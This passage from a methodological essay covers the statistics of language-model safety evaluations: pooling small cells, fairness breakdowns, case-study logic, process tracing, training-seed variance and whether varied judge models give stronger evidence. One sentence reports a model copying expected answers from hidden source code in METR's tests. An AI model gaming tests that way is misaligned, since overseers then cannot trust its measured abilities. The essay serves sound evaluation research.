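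The same bias can make a model look safer than it is. A developer who highlights the best-looking rows, or merges a bad row into a larger category after seeing it, is also choosing cells by their results. Barocas and colleagues want evaluators to document their design choices, and this bias is one reason to do so. A reader who doesn't know how many ways the developer tried splitting the data can't tell how surprising the published split is.

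*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes groups fixed in advance from groups found in the data. If an analyst uses the same data to find a group and to test it, the usual calculations overstate the evidence. Small groups cause the most trouble because they are "both hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance".

One proposed solution is to find groups in one part of the data and test them in another, though a rare group may then be missing from one part. Another, selective inference, adjusts the calculation to account for the analyst having used the same data to choose the group. It is valid only for the selection method it models, and it can make real differences harder to detect. Neither fully solves the problem if the analyst looked at many claims before settling on one.

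Language model developers can get new data more easily than most scientists, because they can usually write more prompts. If a family looks bad, running 15 new prompts from the same template in all ten contexts would give an estimate that the original selection hasn't biased.

### Partial pooling: estimating small cells with help from the others

Partial pooling also reduces false alarms, because it pulls the estimates for small cells toward the overall rate. The simple version treats all cells alike. More elaborate methods use the fact that a cell for older Hispanic women has more in common with other cells for older people, Hispanic people or women than with the rest.

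In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Christine Herlihy, Kimberly Truong and colleagues tested the approach on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They divided the patients into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Even in a test set of 5,000 patients, eight groups had fewer than ten people each, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80.

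The method estimates each group's score as the sum of an overall level, separate effects for race, age and gender, an effect for the group's combination of the three, and effects of medical factors such as earlier hospital visits. It also penalizes large effects. With no penalty, the method returns each group's own score, while a very large penalty gives every group the same average. The researchers choose a penalty between these extremes by checking how well each setting predicts held-out data.

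Herlihy and colleagues tested the estimates by drawing 20 test sets from about 74,000 hospital admissions and treating the results for all the admissions as the truth. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than separate estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two much older and simpler shrinkage methods did about as well, so the gain comes mainly from pooling information across groups, not from structured regression in particular.

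For one measure, the share of returning patients the model missed, the researchers detected no variation between groups. They don't take this as evidence that the model treats the groups equally, because the intervals were so wide that the test could hardly have found a difference.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to several customers who each test the same model on their own data. Its method also adds up effects of attributes and their combinations, but it can use the other customers' results as its starting point. It sets the amount of pooling using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the error in the pooled figures without needing the true values, so no data has to be held back.

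One test evaluated an income classifier, trained on census data from California, in 50 other US states and territories. With a tenth of the data, SureMap roughly halved the error of separate estimates in a typical state, though it did worse in two. In a test of speech recognition with 20 simulated customers, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 for each customer. Adding data from just one other customer was enough for SureMap to outperform methods that used only one customer's data.

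Khodak and colleagues warn that pooling biases the results toward less disparity, which could make a model look fairer than it is. Pooling can hide a small group for which the model performs badly. They advise looking at confidence intervals as well as the estimates.

Pooled estimates are not separate observations, because each row partly reflects the results in all the others. Some of the agreement between rows therefore comes from the method. In the extreme case, where the method finds no sign of real differences, it gives all 40 families the same rate of 2%. The table would look perfectly consistent, but it would contain one estimate printed 40 times. Multiplying likelihood ratios across pooled rows would count the same data repeatedly. To combine the evidence, an analyst has to go back to the raw counts or use the fitted model as a whole.

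### Equal results may be neither expected nor fair

A real and precisely measured difference in performance between two groups still may not mean that the model is unfair. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor will usually do better for some groups than for others.

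For example, suppose patients under 60 have a 10% chance of returning to hospital and those over 60 have a 40% chance, whatever group they belong to. Suppose also that 80% of patients are under 60 in group A and 20% in group B. If a model uses only age and group, its best prediction for every patient is "won't return". It will be wrong for 16% of group A and 34% of group B, and no rule using the same information could do better for either group. A developer could make the error rates equal by reversing the prediction for a random 26% of group A, but this would make the model worse for group A without helping group B.

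Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation to separate such cases from real problems. It reweights the whole population so that, for example, its age mix matches group B's, then compares the reweighted error rate with group B's. Here both error rates are 34%, so age explains the gap. This corrects for differences in mix, much as comparing within contexts does in Simpson's paradox.

Whether age is the right thing to control for depends on how the data came about. It is in this example because the groups differ in age but age affects everyone in the same way. If the same age meant different risks in different groups, controlling for age would not fully explain the gap. In another case, the outcome is more common in one group, but people with the same outcome have similar characteristics in both. The right thing to control for is then the outcome, though this works only if the model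 doesn't use group membership. Pfohl and colleagues confirmed these patterns in simulations. In California census data, people's characteristics explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for predicting income than for predicting enrollment in public health insurance.

A controlled evaluation can also make a bad model look acceptable. The hospital model might guess at random for everyone over 60 because its training data included too few older people. Its errors would still fall mostly on group B, and age would still completely explain the gap.

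Selection bias is harder to deal with, because the data may contain no trace of it. One of the simulations kept 80% of people without the outcome in each group, but only 50% of those with it in the first group and 25% in the second. If half of each group really had the outcome, the data would show rates of 38% and 24%. A model trained on these data would underestimate the risk for everyone, especially in the second group, but would still pass a test on data collected in the same way. But if selection depends only on people's characteristics and group, the best model for each group remains correct for the full population.

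Pfohl and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to state their causal assumptions about how the groups differ, what produces the outcome, and how people came to be in the data. They recommend using these assumptions to choose what to control for, and reporting the controlled results alongside the ordinary breakdown. Their analysis is mostly limited to ideal predictors of yes-or-no outcomes, and it assumes that predicting accurately for each group is the right goal and that the recorded outcomes are correct.

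These results don't transfer directly to safety tests of language models, because a harmful-response rate isn't a prediction. But safety tests have a similar problem, since some prompts are harder to refuse safely than others, and translation can change how hard they are. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate a language model's general robustness from the hardness of each prompt, the difficulty of each language and any extra weakness on a particular prompt in a particular language. It fits this statistical model to 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. Of those configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English, contrary to the usual expectation that safety training works worst in languages with little training data.

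## Can a single model serve as a case with many observations?

Every cell of a breakdown describes the same model, much as every province in a study of India describes the same country. Political scientists often have only one country, war or revolution to study, and they have argued for decades about how much they can learn from it. One lesson from that debate is that the number of observations in a case depends on the claim being tested.

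### How one country becomes many observations

*Designing Social Inquiry* (King, Keohane and Verba, 1994) defines an observation as one measurement of an outcome on one unit. By this definition France isn't an observation, because researchers measure only particular things about it. A study of one country can therefore contain many observations. A researcher can get more by measuring the same thing in new units, measuring something new in the same units, or doing both.

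Their running example is a theory that changes in farm prices cause social unrest. A researcher who has studied India as a whole could measure prices and unrest in each Indian state, or compare India today with India a decade ago. The theory might also predict effects on voting, investment or emigration, which the researcher could measure without adding any units. It might also predict who will take part in the unrest, such as people who depend on cheap food, and interviews could test that.

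Someone testing a single model can also get more observations by adding units, measurements, or both. Running the prompts in ten deployment contexts adds units. So does testing earlier saved versions of the model, just as a study of India could add India a decade ago. Checking whether each refusal also points the user to safer help adds a measurement. Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers adds both, because the unit is then a step of reasoning rather than a response.

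*What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good for?* (Gerring, 2004) defines a case study as the intensive study of one unit in order to understand a larger class of similar units. A case study can still have a very large sample, since a survey of a single country can have far more respondents than there are countries in the world. The invented evaluation, with its 6,000 responses, is therefore a case study if someone cites it as evidence about models in general. If the claim is only about this model, the evaluation is more like an ordinary survey.

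### Provinces can't test a theory of tariffs

King and colleagues warn that the process under study has to take place inside the new units. If the central government sets all tariffs, comparing provinces can't test a theory of how countries set tariffs, however many provinces there are, because no province sets them. For the same reason, studying local governments in India wouldn't explain why countries develop nuclear weapons.

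Operators choose a language model's system prompt, tools and filters separately for each context, but training fixes its weights for all contexts at once. Contexts are therefore suitable units for a claim about system prompts, and Claude Fable 5.1's very different harm rates through the API and on claude.ai are two observations relevant to such a claim. But a claim that a new training method made the model safer is about the training, which happened once, before anyone ran a prompt. Low rates in ten contexts don't show that the method was responsible, because a model that would have been safe without it could have the same rates.

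| Claim | Where the process takes place | Unit to count |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions in the system prompt reduce harm | In each context | Contexts |
| This model rarely helps with fraud | In its response to each request | Families of fraud prompts |
| The new training method reduces harm | In each training run | Training runs |
| The method also works for other developers | In each developer's training | Developers |

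King and colleagues suggest solving the tariff problem by changing the outcome. Provinces don't set tariffs, but their representatives vote on trade bills, and a theory of tariffs may predict how they vote. A claim about training can also have consequences that differ between cells. Suppose the developer had picked 20 of the 40 prompt families at random and used similar prompts in safety training, leaving out the topics of the other 20. If 15 of the 120 harmful responses then came from the covered families and 105 from the rest, the rates would be 0.5% and 3.5%. Because the choice was random, the safety training would be a likely explanation of the difference. With a correlation of 0.1 within families, the difference would be about twice its standard error, so the evidence would be fairly good but not overwhelming.

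This design has its own weakness, because safety training on one topic may make the model more careful about others. If the effect spread completely, both halves would have the same low rate and the training would appear to have done nothing. King and colleagues describe the same problem in India, where unrest in one state can set off unrest in the next.

That spread illustrates their other caution that several units from the same case may not be independent tests. They say dependent observations still add some information unless the old data predict the new data perfectly. They advise researchers not to overstate their certainty and to look carefully at why the observations are related. In the invented evaluation, the design effect shows that 6,000 responses are worth about 131 independent ones once both families and contexts vary. Looking for the reasons can be just as useful. For example,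 if the same six families produce most of the harm in every context, rewriting a system prompt is unlikely to fix the problem.

Even perfectly dependent results can be evidence for a different claim. If every prompt gets the same verdict in all ten contexts, that is good evidence that the choice among those contexts doesn't affect the verdict, which testing in only one context couldn't have shown.

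### Does the invented evaluation meet the conditions?

Anyone who generalizes from a set of cases needs to know what population the cases belong to, whether they are comparable, how they were chosen and how they depend on one another. The invented evaluation does better on some of these points than others.

It is unclear which population a rate "below 3%" describes. It could be the requests users will send next month or all the prompts this developer might have written, and the 40 families are at best a sample of the second. Collier, Brady and Seawright, in *Sources of Leverage in Causal Inference*, repeat a well-known statistics textbook's warning about applying significance tests to convenience samples. That warning applies here, because the prompts are the ones the developer's staff happened to think of. The ten contexts are less of a problem if the product will run only in them.

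The contexts are fairly comparable because each had the same prompts and graders. This resembles the "structured, focused comparison" recommended by George and Bennett in *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences*, in which a researcher asks the same general questions about every case. They say that many earlier case studies were instructive individually but hard to compare or build on. But the same question can mean different things in different contexts. A harmful response might be a paragraph of bad advice in a chat window or a deleted database in an agent with tools. Counting each as one harmful response makes the contexts look more alike than they are. Brady, in *Doing Good and Doing Better*, complains more generally that quantitative researchers can suffer from "a jumble of dissimilar cases".

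The way the developer chose the families could matter a lot. King and colleagues discuss a study of poverty programs by the political scientist Atul Kohli, who selected three Indian states when he already knew both their type of government and how well their programs had worked. Those three states couldn't test his hypothesis, though he largely overcame the problem by also studying local councils within them. A developer could make the same mistake by testing 50 families and dropping ten in which the model did badly. If those ten had an average harm rate of 8%, the rate over all 50 would be 3.2% instead of 2%, and the headline claim would be false. Selection can also bias the measured harm rate upward, as with OpenAI's deliberately difficult safety conversations.

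A hierarchical model can allow for the dependence within families and contexts, but not for the effect of using a single grader.

### When one observation outweighs thousands

The psychologist Donald Campbell changed his mind about single cases. In 1963 he and Julian Stanley wrote that studying one group at one time, with nothing to compare it to, had almost no scientific value. In *"Degrees of Freedom" and the Case Study* (1975), he argued that a good case study provides more evidence than its single case suggests. The theory that explains the main event also predicts many other things about the case, and a careful researcher gives up the theory if most of those predictions are wrong. Gerring credits that paper as the first statement of his own argument about numbers.

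King and colleagues give an example from a study of churches by Verba and others. African Americans learned more civic skills in church than Latinos did, and the researchers thought this was because Protestant congregations tend to run themselves while the Catholic Church is hierarchical. If so, members of hierarchical Protestant churches should resemble Catholics. Episcopalians did, practicing fewer civic skills in church than Baptists even though Episcopalians are generally richer and better educated.

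The same approach can help explain why a model refuses harmful requests. It may recognize that an answer could help someone cause harm, or it may only react to alarming words such as "poison". If all 600 prompts in the invented evaluation contain such words, both explanations predict the same refusals, and 6,000 more responses of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish them. But the explanations predict different responses to a request for poison that avoids the word, and to a harmless question about keeping a dog away from poisonous plants. A few dozen prompts of these kinds would give better evidence of why the model refuses than the whole original test. This works only if the tester writes down the predictions first and reports the ones that fail, since almost any pattern of refusals can seem to fit a theory afterwards.

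Collier and colleagues think this still gives too much weight to the number of observations. They distinguish data-set observations, which are rows in a table with the same measurements for every case, from causal-process observations, which are information about how something came about. A causal-process observation usually doesn't add a case, but it can rule out an explanation that a statistical analysis seemed to support.

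Their clearest example is from the 2000 US presidential election. Television networks announced that Al Gore had won Florida shortly before polls closed in the state's western panhandle, which is in a later time zone. John Lott used a regression to conclude that the announcement lost George W. Bush at least 10,000 votes there. Brady instead asked how many people had yet to vote, how many of them were following the news, how many of those would have heard the announcement, and how it would have affected them. He concluded that Bush lost at most 224 votes, and probably a few dozen.

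A tester can sometimes do the same with a model. Suppose the harm rate falls from 4% to 2% after a developer adds a filter that blocks harmful responses, and the developer credits the filter. If the logs show that the filter blocked only 12 of the 6,000 responses, it can account directly for at most 0.2 points of the 2-point drop. That count is better evidence about the developer's explanation than a comparison across all ten contexts would be.

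King and colleagues also recommend process tracing, which examines the steps that led to an outcome, but they regard it as another way to increase the number of observations. They doubt it can support strong causal conclusions on its own, because several processes may be at work at once. Beck (2010), in *Causal Process “Observation”*, rejects the idea that researchers can meaningfully add such evidence to a quantitative data set. Beck is right that a log entry doesn't belong in a table as another row. But in the filter example, the log limits how much of the table's result the filter can explain, and it can do this without being added to the table.

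### Process tracing with likelihood ratios

Process tracers often sort evidence into four tests. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, explains them with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer, John Straker. A straw-in-the-wind test makes a hypothesis slightly more or less plausible. The bill for expensive women's clothing in Straker's pocket suggests that he needed money. Failing a hoop test eliminates a hypothesis, but passing doesn't prove it. One suspect passes such a test because he was carrying a possible murder weapon. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a hypothesis, while failing weakens it only slightly. A doubly decisive test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the others.

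The same clue can belong to different tests, depending on what the investigator assumes. The suspect with the weapon is timid. If a timid man could never commit a savage murder, he is innocent, but if it is merely unlikely, his manner only casts some doubt on his guilt. The likelihood ratio replaces these categories with a continuous scale, as these invented probabilities show:

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
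|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 99% | 50% | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 99% | 1% | 99 | 0.01 |

Fairfield and Charman (2017) develop this approach in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*. To show how it works, they reanalyze Fairfield's earlier study of taxes on economic elites, using explicit Bayesian analysis in place of the four tests the study originally used.

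Suppose a model refuses a request either because it recognizes harm or because it reacts to alarming words and then writes a plausible justification. A researcher reads what the model wrote before refusing and finds that it discussed how someone could misuse the answer. If the chance of this is 80% under the first explanation and 50% under the second, the likelihood ratio is 1.6, so the evidence is weak (a "straw in the wind"). The researcher then finds and suppresses the internal activity that represents alarming words and sends the request again. The model still refuses. If the chance of this is 90% under the first explanation and 10% under the second, the ratio is 9.

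If the two results are conditionally independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 14.4, and a reader who began at even odds should be 94% confident that the model recognizes harm. A skeptic might reply that the researcher probably suppressed only part of the activity, so a model reacting to alarming words would still refuse 40% of the time. That would lower the ratio for that experiment to 2.25, the combined ratio to 3.6, and the reader's confidence to 78%.

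None of these probabilities comes from data, which is the usual objection to the method. Fairfield and Charman accept that researchers can't specify such probabilities unambiguously, but they think explicit analysis is still useful for locating the source of a disagreement. Here the source is how completely the experiment suppressed the activity, so the reader and the skeptic would do better to check that than to argue about the transcript. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield 2021) answers later doubts about whether the method is practical and worth the effort.

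Evidence about process in a language model can come from its written reasoning, logs of its tool use, records of its training and experiments on its internal activity. Written reasoning may misrepresent the process behind an answer, just as politicians' statements may misrepresent their motives. Collier and colleagues raise this problem with a study by Nina Tannenwald, who found that US officials objected to nuclear weapons on moral grounds in private discussions during the Korean and Vietnam wars. This supports her theory that a taboo held them back, but they might have been hiding their real motives. A log of a model's actions is harder to dismiss. If a log shows that a model copied the expected answer from hidden source code, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, its success on that task doesn't demonstrate ordinary programming skill.

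An experiment on one prompt may not reveal why the model refuses a different one. A study by Susan Stokes, also described by Collier and colleagues, suggests a compromise. She compared 38 Latin American presidents statistically to find out why some adopted free-market policies after campaigning against them, then examined the decisions of three of them in detail. A tester could likewise run the full evaluation and trace the process in a few families, preferably picked at random rather than for their interesting transcripts.

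### Treating a sample as the whole population

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) recounts his example, in which two researchers test the same hypothesis, each with 20 words, and get statistically significant results that contradict each other. Each researcher has treated 20 words as the entire language, so the calculation allows for chance differences in everything except the choice of words.

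A developer who tests 40 prompt families and claims a result for all requests makes the mistake Clark described if the margin of error ignores how the families differ. Clark's remedy was to treat the words in an experiment as a random sample. Clustered standard errors and hierarchical models do the same for prompts.

Ecologists call a closely related mistake pseudoreplication. Stuart Hurlbert's *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984) includes an experiment on whether leaves rot faster at one depth of a lake than at another. If a researcher puts eight bags of leaves in one spot at each depth, the bags measure those two spots quite precisely. But any two spots in a lake differ somewhat, even at the same depth, so a difference between them may have nothing to do with depth. The eight bags in each spot are samples from a single replicate, meaning one independent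 trial of the treatment. Hurlbert checked 176 published field experiments and found this kind of error in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests.

Suppose we compare two training methods by training one model with each and collecting 6,000 responses from both. This is the same experiment, with the responses in place of the bags and each model in place of a single spot.

### For a claim about training, one model is one observation

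A single model gives no estimate of how much results vary between training runs. That estimate isn't needed for a claim about a released model, because everyone who uses the model gets the same weights. But the variation matters if a developer says that a training method produces safe models, or expects the next model trained with it to be safe.

A number called the random seed determines the random choices in training, such as the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training data. Suppose that changing only the seed typically moves a model's true harm rate by 1 percentage point, and that a developer trains one model with an old method and one with a new method. If the methods are equally good, the two models' true rates will still differ by 2 points or more about one time in six, and measuring both rates perfectly would not change that. With five models per method,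 a difference of 2 points between the averages would be about three standard errors.

The size of this variation depends on what researchers measure. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained the same image classifier repeatedly with different seeds. The models had almost identical accuracy on the standard test, but their accuracy varied more than ten times as much on heavily pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many solutions fit the training data and the standard test equally well, and which one a training run finds depends on chance.

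Language models can differ even more. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of one small language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the seed. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

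In a disaggregated evaluation, then, the average may stay about the same from one training run to the next even if the pattern across cells doesn't. Suppose again that each of the 40 families has a 17.5% chance of being a weak spot, independently in each training run. Every run would have about seven weak spots and an average rate near 2%, but any two runs would share only about one weak spot. Knowing one model's weak families would tell a developer almost nothing about where the next model would fail. Real runs use much of the same data, so they probably share more weaknesses than this.

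*PolyPythias* (2025), by Oskar van der Wal and colleagues, reports more reassuring results. It examines 50 training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes. Apart from a few outlying runs, training followed a very similar course from one seed to the next. However, the largest of these models has 410 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot, and the study measured language abilities rather than how often the models do harm. Refusals may not be equally stable, since the earlier studies found most of the variation outside the standard tests.

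Small differences between runs can also change which model appears to be better. Benito-Santos and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych of two systems that find names in text. A favorable random seed could raise a system's score by about 1%, enough to make a mediocre system appear to be the best.

Benito-Santos and colleagues tested whether language models detect sexism better in English than in Spanish. They collected 36 scores from six language models, each trained on only one of the two languages, and used a statistical model that treats the six as a sample from a larger population. This method uses all 36 scores without treating them as if they came from 36 different models. But the six models share just three basic designs, so they provide little information about how much other designs would differ.

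Few developers can afford to train a frontier model five times. Some could repeat only the safety training, which usually costs much less, using different seeds on the same base model. The results would support a claim about the safety training's effect on that base model, but not on a new one. Testing saved versions from a single run is cheaper still, but it doesn't replace a second run, because every version has the same random starting point.

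## Is evidence from different kinds of test worth more than repeated evidence from one kind?

A second training run is expensive, but a developer can usually afford to test the same model in a second way, such as grading the responses with another judge model or reading an agent's logs as well as its answers. Most scientists would expect this to help more than repeating the first test. Philosophers call that expectation the variety-of-evidence thesis: other things being equal, varied evidence supports a claim more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence. The thesis has exceptions, and whether an evaluation is one of them depends largely on how its tests go wrong.

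### When one judge is better than two

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found the exceptions by modelling scientific instruments, and their analysis applies equally well to judge models. Suppose a judge reads a model's responses and either passes or fails the model. The judge is reliable with probability *r*, but nobody knows in advance whether it is. A reliable judge passes the model exactly when the headline claim is true. An unreliable judge passes it with probability *a*, whether or not the claim is true.

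The likelihood ratio for a single pass is

[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] / [(1 − *r*)*a*].

With *r* = *a* = 0.2, this is 0.36/0.16 = 2.25. If a second judge with unrelated faults also passes the model, the results are conditionally independent and the ratio is 2.25² = 5.06. If the first judge passes the model again instead, the ratio is

[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*²] / [(1 − *r*)*a*²] = 0.232/0.032 = 7.25.

In this case, the less varied evidence is stronger. A reader who started at even odds would be 88% confident in the claim after two passes from one judge, but 84% confident after one pass from each of two judges.

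This is because repeated agreement is also evidence about the judge. An unreliable judge rarely passes anything here, so two passes suggest that the judge isn't choosing at random. For the reader who started at even odds, the probability that the single judge is reliable rises from 20% to 38% after one pass and to 76% after two. With two judges, each one's probability of being reliable reaches only 46%, because each has passed the model just once.

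With *r* = *a* = 0.5 the order reverses, and the ratios are 5 for one judge and 9 for two. A second pass from the single judge adds less here, because the reader trusted the judge more to begin with and an unreliable judge would often pass the model twice by luck. In general, one judge is better when (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is more than 1/2. That covers about 15% of the possible combinations of *r* and *a*, which does not mean there is a 15% chance of meeting such a case.

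In Bovens and Hartmann's own example, a good test result has a 90% chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false, again with *r* = *a* = 0.2. A reader who starts out 50% confident in the hypothesis reaches 80% with one instrument and 77% with two. The difference is small but enough to refute the thesis as a universal rule.

### Do unreliable judges err at random?

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science seldom give random results. For example, if a researcher computes the correlation between two columns of data that have nothing to do with the hypothesis, the result is worthless as evidence, but running the same command again will produce the same number. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the second run of an unreliable procedure could give a different result, so a match would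 count in the procedure's favor.

Claveau therefore replaces the random judge with a biased one. An unreliable judge now either passes every model, with probability *a*, or fails every model. After one pass, a second pass from the same judge is certain whether the judge is reliable or biased, so it adds no evidence. The results for two separate judges don't change.

| Evidence | *r* = *a* = 0.2 | *r* = *a* = 0.5 |
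|---|---|---|
| One pass | 2.25 | 3 |
| Two passes from one judge, random errors | 7.25 | 5 |
| Two passes from one judge, consistent errors | 2.25 | 3 |
| One pass from each of two judges | 5.06 | 9 |

With consistent errors, two judges are better than one for every value of *r* and *a* strictly between 0 and 1.

Claveau's version is much closer to a judge model with a systematic error. A judge that overlooks a certain kind of harm will overlook it again on a second reading, and at temperature zero it should give the same verdict every time. Random errors would be more likely to come from a human rater who clicks without reading, or a software fault that attaches verdicts to the wrong responses. Repeating a question is a sensible check in those cases, because an inattentive rater will often contradict an earlier answer.

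Most judges will be somewhere between the two models, and Claveau's conclusion requires only a little consistency. If an unreliable judge repeats its first verdict with probability *s* and otherwise chooses afresh, then with *r* = *a* = 0.2, two judges are better once *s* is above about 13%. The design-effect formula gives a correlation of at least 0.5 for the repeated ratings in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, so real judges are probably well above that threshold.

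Both models assume that an unreliable judge's verdict contains no information, so neither describes a judge that is merely lenient. A judge that misses half of all harmful responses is still useful to anyone who knows about the bias, because they can double its count. Claveau mentions this sort of miscalibration but leaves it for later work. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), by Osimani and Landes, comes closer to modeling it. In their model, even reliable sources make mistakes, and unreliable ones lean toward a favorable report but can still carry some information.

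For example, a reliable judge might pass 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, while a lenient judge passes 95% and 50%. If each judge is equally likely to be either kind, two passes from the same judge are 6.6 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, and one pass from each of two judges is 9.5 times as likely. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, gives the general condition for this setup. Passes from two judges are stronger evidence than two passes from one judge whenever a pass from a reliable judge is stronger evidence than a pass from a lenient one. That will nearly always be true of judge models, since a pass from a lenient judge is weak evidence almost by definition.

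### A second cell can lower confidence

Variety can also mean testing different consequences of a claim, as the cells of a disaggregated evaluation do, usually with the same judge. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, find that when sources in this arrangement are consistently biased, a favorable result from a second cell can leave a reader less confident in the claim than the first result alone did.

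Their example uses a demanding test. Applied to an evaluation, it gives a safe model a 33% chance of really meeting the standard in any one cell and an unsafe model a 1% chance. The judge has a 75% chance of being reliable, an 8% chance of being biased towards passing everything, and a 17% chance of being biased towards failing everything. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the model is safe becomes 79% confident after the first pass. The table shows the reader's confidence after a second pass. Claveau and Grenier give the first two results, and the other two follow from the same assumptions.

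| Source of the second pass | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| Same judge, same cell | 79% |
| Same judge, different cell | 67% |
| Different judge, same cell | 94% |
| Different judge, different cell | 93% |

Even a safe model would meet the standard in both cells only about one time in nine, so two passes look suspicious. The probability that the judge passes everything rises from 8% to 39% after the first pass and to 67% after the second. The unbroken run of passes in the second section became weaker evidence for the same reason, but here two cells are enough to cause this, even with a judge that most people would consider fairly trustworthy.

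Tests like this aren't rare. A rule that a prompt family passes only if none of its 150 responses is harmful would pass a model with a true harmful-response rate of 2% about 5% of the time, and a model with a rate of 5% about once in 2,000 tries. Claveau and Grenier point out that medical screening tests, too, are more often better at clearing healthy people than at detecting sick ones. But a pass in a second cell is always worth more than another pass in the first if a safe model's chance of passing a cell is at least as high as an unsafe model's chance of failing it.

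The last two rows of the table matter more for planning an evaluation. Changing the judge raises the reader's confidence to at least 93%, whichever cell the second result comes from. Changing only the cell lowers it. In this model, a second judge with unrelated faults always adds more than a repeat by the first. A second cell adds less than a repeat in 28% of the possible combinations of numbers if the judge is the same, and in 18% if the judge is different. Claveau and Grenier warn against treating these shares as probabilities too. They conclude that variety is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions.

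### Judges that are only partly independent

Real judges are usually partly related. Two from different developers, for example, may have learned from much of the same text. Claveau tried to cover such cases with a measure that runs from 0, for fully shared faults, to 1, for unrelated ones. Surprisingly, making two sources slightly more independent could weaken the evidence, though only if each source was at least 82% likely to be unreliable. When Claveau and Grenier added different consequences to the model, this could happen however reliable the sources were.

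Landes found a mistake in the measure: it gives negative probabilities for some values. If a source has a 2.5% chance of being reliable and 90% of unreliable sources are biased toward passing, then at a setting of 0.2 the probability that the first source is reliable and the second is biased toward passing is −0.03%. Landes proposes a simpler measure, a weighted average of the two extremes, which can't produce negative probabilities. With this measure, the new exceptions in Claveau's model disappear, and more independence always means stronger evidence. Landes doesn't claim that the whole thesis holds, because Bovens and Hartmann's exceptions remain. The table above is still valid because it compares only the extremes and doesn't use the faulty measure.

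On Landes's measure, a second judge adds much less when the two judges may share a fault. With *r* = *a* = 0.2 and consistent errors, one judge gives a ratio of 2.25 and two unrelated judges give 5.06. If there is a 10% chance that the judges share the same condition, whether reliable or biased, the ratio for two passes falls to 3.9. At 50% it is 2.6, which is much closer to the ratio for one judge than to the ratio for two unrelated judges.

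### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers have directly tested the assumption that faults are independent. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 versions of one program written at two universities and ran each on a million test inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but limited the conclusion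 to the one problem they had studied.

In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to particular faults in the code. The programmers had not copied each other, but some had made the same logical error. Others had made quite different errors that caused failures on the same awkward inputs.

Difficult inputs alone can make two programs fail together ten times as often as independence would predict. Suppose each program fails on 1% of inputs, all of them in the hardest tenth, where it fails 10% of the time. Even if the programs fail independently on those hard inputs, both will fail on 0.1% of all inputs, compared with the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent across all inputs. Similarly, if subtle harms are hard for any reader to recognize, two judge models will tend to miss the same harmful responses even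 if they have no training in common.

A second version still helps in this example, since both programs fail together only a tenth as often as either fails alone. But it would be a mistake to estimate how often both fail by multiplying their failure rates. Experiments can't justify that calculation when the rates are very low, as Butler and Finelli argue for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two judges each missed one harmful response in 1,000 and their errors were independent, one in a million would get past both, and no developer has enough known harmful responses to check that.

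Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) says that cost used to limit the method mainly to safety-critical systems, but that people have begun experimenting with it now that language models write programs cheaply. If a single language model writes all the versions, they share a more obvious source of error than Knight and Leveson's versions did.

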